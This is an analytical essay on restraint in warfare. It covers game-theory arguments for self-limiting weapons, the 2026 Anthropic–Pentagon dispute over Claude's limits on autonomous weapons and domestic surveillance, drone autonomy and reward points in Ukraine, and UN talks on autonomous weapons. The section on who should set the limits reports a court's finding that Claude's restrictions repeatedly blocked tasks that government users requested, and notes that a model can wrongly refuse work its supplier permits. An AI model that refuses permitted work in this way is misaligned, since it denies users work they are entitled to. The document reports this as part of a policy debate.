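The limits discussed so far restrain how a state fights. Patell and Guest consider limits on whether it attacks at all, which they argue a state has reason to accept for its own safety. They imagine the United States about to build AI so powerful that no rival could resist it. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. The United States would then be safer if it could convince rivals that it would not use this advantage to destroy them.

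Patell and Guest use a simple game to explain why promises and expensive gestures would not be enough. In the game, one state will soon have overwhelming power. If it is aggressive, it gains V, say 100, by overpowering its rival and nothing extra by leaving the rival alone.

- If it forfeits 40 for breaking its promise, it still comes out 60 ahead by attacking, so the promise is worthless.
- If it forfeits 120, attacking leaves it 20 worse off than keeping its word, so it holds back.
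- If it spends 120 in advance to show goodwill, that money is gone whatever it does next. Attacking still adds 100, so it attacks.

A penalty therefore works only if it applies to the attack itself and exceeds the gain. The gain from overwhelming power might be enormous, and a penalty that looks severe today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made rich. The country's intentions could also change once it had the power, or a new government could take over.

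*Active shields*, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, avoid the need for a penalty. Patell and Guest define them as weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use. For example, a missile might fire only after its sensors had detected an enemy attack. A state whose whole arsenal worked like this could not strike first, even if it wanted to.

The shields could prevent a war even if they were imperfect and the rival didn't fully trust them. In the same game, the rival loses c if it starts a preventive war, and a larger amount, V<sub>B</sub>, if it waits and the other state overpowers it. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is below c/V<sub>B</sub>. For example, if it would lose 40 by starting a war and 100 by being overpowered, it waits when it thinks that chance is under 40%. Shields that lowered its estimate from 50% to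 30% would prevent the war.

There is some precedent for a state giving up an advantage in this way. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than the ability to win.

### Why a rival may doubt the shields

Patell and Guest set three conditions for active shields to reassure anybody:

1. The rival must be confident that each weapon really has the constraint, that nobody can take it out, and that the other state isn't secretly building weapons without it.
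2. The shields must make up a large enough part of the arsenal. Otherwise the state could attack with the rest.
3. Neither side must be able to deceive the shields. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked.

The third condition also undermines the negotiations, because each side has an incentive to propose unlocking conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. Inspections create a related problem, since a rival that learns enough about the sensors to trust them may also learn how to blind them.

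A simpler constraint would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest suggest *geofencing*, in which a weapon disables itself outside a permitted area. The weapon only has to determine where it is, which is much easier than determining whether its owner has been attacked. They give the example of a Minuteman that switches itself off when it enters an enemy's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate, which is a Minuteman's purpose. Its owner would need a way to remove the restriction after an attack, which again requires determining whether an attack has happened. Geofencing suits air defences and short-range drones better, since they can work over their owner's territory.

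Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept active shields today, and they aren't sure it should. An army with shields would suffer the full loss of capability in a war it had good reason to start, such as one to defend an ally whose danger the sensors did not register. Its rivals could keep ordinary weapons unless a treaty bound them too.

They cite permissive action links as some support for the idea that a state can credibly lock its weapons. The Minuteman case is evidence against this. McNamara had ordered the locks, had authority over the missiles and could have sent an inspector to any silo, yet he wrongly believed for about forty years that the locks had worked. A foreign government would have far less access, and the military it was judging would have reason to mislead it.

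## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

A military can open a lock it owns, as Strategic Air Command did at the Minuteman silos. It has less control over a limit that a supplier maintains through a contract and a model's training. To remove it, the military must persuade, pressure or replace the supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon tried all three with Anthropic over two limits on the use of its Claude models.

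### Google and Microsoft

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The programme continued without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, now runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

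Microsoft, by contrast, restricted a military customer that year. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company cut the unit off from some storage and AI services, though it kept other business with the Israeli military. It acted only after the press reports, and by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

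### From a contract to a blacklist

The American military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer.

In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in a later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic said it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

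An *"any lawful use" clause* lets a government customer use a system for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's usage policy says. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that applied the demand for such clauses to all suppliers. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the department's contracts for AI services and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

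Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24, the day the company's weaker scaling policy took effect. He gave Amodei until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence, or label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. He refused on February 26.

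The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and a six-month phase-out. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Formal letters dated March 3 followed. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never before designated an American company this way.

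Hours after the February announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a marked area within the next hour might meet the directive's standard without seeing a target.

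The directive also requires legal reviews and realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

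The Pentagon could therefore approve a weapon in which Claude chose and attacked targets by itself, and the weapon could comply with both the law and the directive. Anthropic's exception would prohibit this use of Claude, which an "any lawful use" clause would allow.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI's stated limits resemble Anthropic's. In principles published on July 8, the company says its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

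The contract wording OpenAI published in February is looser. It permits use for all lawful purposes and bars using the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which may be less than human control of each attack, so a government lawyer could argue that the clause forbids little that the directive allows.

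OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later secretary could not loosen them for its models. It also supplies the models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to install in a drone, and runs its own filters. In March, after public criticism, it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Google and xAI do not appear to have published their classified contracts, so the comparison relies on February press reports about xAI and April reporting by The Information about Google.

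| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | Everything outside the two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic, through its contract and Claude's training |
| OpenAI (February and March wording) | All lawful purposes | None where law or policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance of Americans | The government on what is lawful; OpenAI on its own filters |
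| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | The government; Google has no veto |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported | The government |

The Pentagon evidently could accept a contract that mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance. It seems to have objected mainly to a supplier that could decide for itself when a limit applied.

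### Who should set the limits on force

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so a vendor should not be able to veto a military operation that an elected government and its courts consider lawful. Otherwise, a military with a dozen AI suppliers might have to plan around a dozen private codes of conduct. The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon took a similar view and left the president and the defense secretary to weigh such risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

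A commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. The court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic has said that its two exceptions had not obstructed any mission. Both statements could be true, since a model can wrongly refuse a task that its supplier permits.

This argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. As with law-following agents in government, "lawful" may in practice mean whatever the executive branch's own lawyers accept.

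Anthropic argues that current models are too unreliable to use safely in autonomous weapons. In February, Amodei accepted that such weapons may eventually be necessary for national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Better test results could therefore overturn the argument for this exception. The Pentagon also has its own reasons to care about reliability, since a weapon that misidentifies people may fire on American soldiers. The exception adds little if the department tests its weapons properly, but it matters more if officials are tempted to skip the tests during a war.

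The limit on surveillance is a clearer case of restraint towards third parties, because a more accurate system would intrude further. Amodei argued that the law lags behind what AI can do. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get long-term phone location records from a carrier. But agencies can often buy similar data from brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to purchases.

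Suppose an agency buys the shop chain's record of its visitors and combines it with location data and browsing histories. Each purchase may be lawful. If an analyst needed two days to profile one person, it would take three million analysts one year to profile 330 million Americans. That much labour made mass profiling impractical, but a model like Claude could do most of the work.

Anthropic can change its own limits, as it did with its promise to pause training, which weakens its position. A statute would protect people more reliably and address the objection that nobody elected Anthropic. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress acts, a person's protection from lawful but intrusive analysis depends on which company won the contract.

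### How narrow the two exceptions were

During the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In a June interview, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have violated the company's red lines.

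His answer follows from the wording of the exceptions. A strike is not fully autonomous if an officer approves it, even if software found the target. The officer might give each target as little thought as the shop guard who approves three hundred matches an hour gives each match. The surveillance exception covers only Americans, so it does not protect a family in Minab. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for most of the work that leads up to an attack.

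The evidence for what Claude did varies in quality. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* covers a BBC investigation in which former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, described Claude as part of Maven, where it and other language models helped identify potential targets. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

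| Use of Claude | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Military operations of some kind, from 2024 | Stated in the appeals court's April order |
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Press reports |
| Intelligence work and operations in the Iran war | Press reports, including the BBC's sources |
| Identifying potential targets through Maven | The BBC's sources |
| The Minab strike | No public evidence either way; Anthropic says it does not know |

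Anthropic's ignorance about Minab also suggests that the two exceptions would be hard to enforce, since a military at war has good reasons to keep its use of Claude secret.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One law, Section 3252 of the US code's title on the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The lawsuit over that designation went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other law, Section 4713 of the title on public contracts, dates from 2018 and concerns manipulation by "any person". Challenges to designations under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

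| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' business | Section 4713 designation |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the measures | April 8: three judges left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | The government had appealed against the March ruling; no appeal against the August ruling appears to have been reported | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending |

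Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". The Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which Lin found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. But her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

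The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. At the May hearing, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

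Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They write that she thought Anthropic met the definition, but that would support the majority, so their sentence is probably missing a "not".

The definition also matters to other suppliers. Section 4713 mentions sabotage, malicious functions and people who "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier's reasons are irrelevant. On that reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain orders could be treated like one that hides a fault in it. A supplier that insists on restraint would then risk its own contract and its sales to every defence contractor.

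On October 13, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It wrote that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no broad legal questions, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

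For now, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Under Lin's order, contractors may still use Claude in unrelated business, and other agencies may buy it.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline, which expired in late August. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On October 5 an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

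The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Removal had taken more than seven months, partly because Claude was embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play". The delay gave Anthropic some temporary protection while its rivals adapted their models, but the Pentagon had several willing replacements.

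Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described the position in less absolute terms. Asked on November 20 whether the department used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. That conflicts with Anthropic's petition, which describes an offer that kept only two restrictions, although Michael may have meant the company's earlier terms.

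Trump met Amodei twice at the White House around the end of September, which the BBC took as a sign of better relations. No settlement appears to have followed by late November.

### What the stand cost and earned

The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the contract's full value was slightly more than one day's revenue.

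The designation also affected other customers, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. It made that estimate in a lawsuit where a larger loss helps its case. Its share prospectus, which carries legal penalties for misleading investors, warns only that the company "may experience material revenue losses", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The venture firm 1789 Capital, which has ties to Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions.

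Consumers reacted quickly in Anthropic's favour. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from February 27 to February 28, TechCrunch reported in March. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday of the blacklisting and another 51% the next day, and the app reached the top of Apple's US chart. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed over 1.5 million participants, but its own count included people who had only shared a message or signed up. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal.

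These effects are small compared with Anthropic's sales to businesses. Even a million new subscribers paying $20 a month would add only $60 million a quarter, about a third of 1% of third-quarter revenue. The number of business customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 30, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
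|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the designation. Investors increased their valuation of the company from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and it raised about $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

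Anthropic's revenue growth does not show that the stand paid for itself, because the company was already growing extremely fast. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 nearly equalled its total for the previous three years, and the blacklisting came only in the last five weeks of that quarter. The growth could also hide a large loss. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $3 billion (an invented figure), that would be about 9% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and the table would still show rapid growth.

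Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, lists unpopular Claude models, stronger competition and seasonal demand among the possible explanations. If model quality explains the weaker quarter, it probably explains much of the stronger one too.

OpenAI's revenue also grew strongly in 2026, although it had accepted the Pentagon's terms and faced the boycott. Enough customers switched apps over the dispute to change the app charts for a few days, but neither company's revenue shows that customers rewarded Anthropic for its limits or punished OpenAI for accepting the terms. Neither company has published data on why business customers signed or cancelled contracts, which would give a clearer answer.

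## Autonomy in drones in the war in Ukraine

Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons applied to a model that runs on large servers. Some attack drones in Ukraine instead carry steering software on a small onboard computer, so neither the supplier nor an officer can intervene once the drone loses contact. Both armies want this software because each jams the other's radio signals.

### What jamming does to a drone

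The typical small attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from its camera through goggles. Jammers broadcast noise on the same frequencies, often from on or near the vehicle under attack, so the radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres. A drone that loses its pilot there will usually miss, but it may still hit if it can keep steering itself towards the target.

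"Autonomy" can refer to any of three functions:

- *Navigation* gets the drone to an area without satellite signals, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images.
- *Target lock*, or terminal guidance, takes over after a person has chosen the target. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software follows it until impact.
- *Independent target selection* means that the software searches an area and decides what to attack.

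Both armies use the first two, but independent selection is much rarer. Activists say drones able to strike on their own have been deployed in some instances but not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

An army can also get round jamming without giving up human control. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) blamed Russian drones, especially fibre-optic ones, for turning a 15-mile strip behind the front into a "kill zone". The cable lets the pilot turn the drone away until the last moment, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag.

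### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The published hit rates come from researchers and officials who had no controlled trial to rely on. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at the Ukrainian government agency Brave1, gave Reuters higher hit rates in 2024. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published the comparison most favourable to autonomous guidance in March 2025.

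| Source | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% reach the target | No figure | Field research |
| Makarchuk | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Official's estimate, and a prediction for guided drones |
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% | Analyst's estimate, drawing on Ukrainian officials and manufacturers |

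Officials and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high hit rates. Guided drones may also go to better crews, or to places where the target is easy to recognise. A drone can reach its target without destroying it, and one that locks on to the wrong vehicle still counts as a hit.

Whether guidance saves money depends heavily on the hit rate without it. In early 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for about $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each. That summer the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract of about $50 million to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, or about $1,500 each. If a kit raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, the cost per hit falls from about $3,900 to $2,800. If unguided drones already hit 40% of the time, each hit costs $1,450 without the kit, and adding it would raise the cost. A simple module at a hypothetical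 price of $100 would save money in both cases if it also raised the hit rate to 75%.

Those kits would equip less than 1% of the planned drones. Other companies also sell guidance, so the true share of drones with it was higher, but most pilots in 2025 still steered their drones all the way to the target.

With target lock, a person chooses the target but may then be unable to change it. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If a civilian steps out beside a targeted truck during that time, the pilot can turn the drone away only if the link still works. If the link is lost, the software keeps following the truck and doesn't check for bystanders. Nothing like Arkin's ethical governor appears to be in use on these drones.

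### Ten times as much for a prisoner

Ukraine rewards its drone units for strikes through a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or e-Points. A unit submits at least two videos of a strike. If officials confirm it, the unit earns points to spend on drones and other equipment in a government online marketplace. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Brave1's chief executive told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 400 units have received about 500,000 items, and orders have reached $1 billion, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026).

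The current tariff is secret. The last detailed values were published in November 2025, when DroneXL (2025) reported on an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme.

| Confirmed result | Points |
|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 12, up from 6 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |

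*How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine*, an August 2026 article co-written by Mills, still listed 12 points for killing a soldier, though it may have repeated the old figure.

On these figures, capturing an infantryman is worth ten times as much as killing one. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* explains that Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange for its own, and quotes Fedorov as saying that putting a price on lives had become "pretty much emotionless". In July 2026 Ukraine also introduced cash rewards, including nearly 2,000 Swiss francs for capturing a Russian soldier, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (Felber, 2026).

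A capture takes longer than a strike because somebody has to guide the prisoner to Ukrainian lines. Suppose a crew could fly four strikes, each with a 40% chance of killing an infantryman, in the time one capture attempt takes. The strikes would earn 19 points on average, so the capture attempt would earn more on average if it had more than a 16% chance of success. If a prisoner earned only 12 points, even a certain capture would earn less than the strikes.

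The military rewards this restraint because it can exchange prisoners for captured Ukrainian soldiers. In the buyer's condition, the benefit B is a Ukrainian soldier's return, and the capability cost C is the strikes the drone crew gives up. Nobody has to value the Russian prisoner's life for its own sake. The reward also works while Russia goes on killing Ukrainians, because a prisoner's exchange value doesn't depend on Russia showing the same restraint.

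The incentive is still weak for a crew that sees little chance of a capture. Stern's *Ukraine launches drone combat reward system* describes a Russian soldier in a field who notices a drone when it is nearly upon him, throws his hands above his head and runs. A Ukrainian brigade killed him in April 2026. The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who clearly surrenders, but a man who raises his hands and runs may be surrendering or just terrified. The Post couldn't independently verify the brigade's videos.

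Civilians have no such exchange value, and the reported point values include neither a reward for calling off a strike to spare one nor a deduction for killing one. Ukraine could add either, since the government changes the point values whenever it wants different results. On December 4, for example, it offered air defence units five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Russian drone as for an ordinary propeller-driven one. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones* reports that the ministry wants units to use new equipment such as fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets. Letting software fire at a drone is much less dangerous to people than letting it fire at a vehicle, although debris and stray shots can still hurt someone below.

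### Which limits last under fire

People still choose the target on most attack drones, partly because commanders themselves need them to. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, and software that can't tell them apart will destroy some of its own side's. A pilot also notices things that a classifier may miss, such as that a vehicle is already a wreck. Commanders would have less reason to rely on pilots for this choice if recognition software improved, or if jamming became so heavy that pilots couldn't see a target long enough to mark it.

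Armies lose less from time limits than from other restraints on autonomous drones. Governments agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Small drones already have short flights because their batteries run out in well under an hour. Larger drones that can circle for hours would need a deliberate limit, so the army would lose some of the endurance it had paid for.

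A geographic boundary works only while the drone can determine its position, and jamming of satellite signals can prevent that. Navigation by camera restores this ability, so the software that makes a drone more independent can also keep it inside an area. The boundary can become outdated when the front moves, and one drawn around the strip behind the front does not protect the people who still live there. No public data show how often units on either side set such limits.

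Russia may have gone further in letting drones select their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. The agency belongs to one side in the war, and the computer in a wrecked drone can show what the drone was able to do, but not whether its software chose the target or a pilot marked it before the link failed. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports campaigners' claims that autonomous weapons have been tested or deployed in Ukraine, but nobody has published a reliable count.

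The evidence of drone attacks on civilians is much stronger and mostly concerns drones with human pilots. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by attacking civilians with short-range drones in Kherson province. It put the deaths since July 2024 at almost 150. Live video let the operators see whom they were attacking. Russia denies targeting civilians.

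A rule that a human must choose the target would not have saved these people, because humans chose them. Such a rule protects against a machine's mistakes and against attacks that no commander wants, but it does not stop an operator who means to kill civilians unless somebody reviews the videos and punishes him. Autonomy could make punishing him harder, because he could blame the software.

### What the UN experts drafted

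Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, according to its chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms that the group reached consensus on the night of September 4.

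The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers meant it for. Under this reading, a system counts as selecting targets if the people planning an attack have only named a class, such as tanks, and the system finds its own targets within it, but not if they have already picked out a particular formation.

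A drone that can only follow a truck its pilot has marked would therefore probably not meet the definition, but one that can also search for trucks would, even when its pilot chooses the target. A software update could change whether thousands of drones meet the definition.

The agreed text requires control and human judgement to comply with the law of war, and restricts systems that can't comply with it. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had praised the prohibitions in an earlier draft and urged states not to weaken the definition. Russia and the United States then had several safeguards cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the cuts. The two countries also had a requirement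 for humans to review targets identified by AI removed, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on these revisions on the last day.

Any army wants its weapons to be reliable, so the two governments probably objected to a legal duty that others could hold them to. Neither answered the Post's questions. Turkey, which exports armed drones, accepted the text but stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

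### What the November conference decided

The Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that fifty states had asked for a strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding treaty remains possible, but every party would have to agree to it.

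Russia led the opposition. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The United States still hesitated to accept binding rules. Reports conflict about France and Germany, which Bot Mutiny lists among the fifty states and Antena 3 lists among the opponents of a binding law.

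| Government | Position on new rules | What it is buying or fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions; each state decides how humans keep control | The V2U, which Ukraine says can choose targets |
| United States | Prefers national controls; reluctant to accept a binding treaty | Guidance kits for Ukraine; $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget |
| China | Willing to consider a protocol, by consensus | Uncrewed combat aircraft shown at its 2025 military parade, with unknown autonomy |
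| Ukraine | Supports or is open to a protocol | Drones with target lock, interceptors, autonomous turrets |

The Russian and American positions are consistent with what each country buys. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms from its AI suppliers. In June, President Trump ordered it to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, so American delegates were resisting outside rules while the United States was still revising its own.

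Ukraine's position conflicts less with its purchases than it seems to. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A turret that shoots down drones could remain legal under such a treaty, and a ban on weapons that target people would help Ukraine if Russia obeyed it. China risks little by being open to a treaty while Russia can be expected to block it.

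Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They would have wide support, since 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined the cluster munitions ban. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in this war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.
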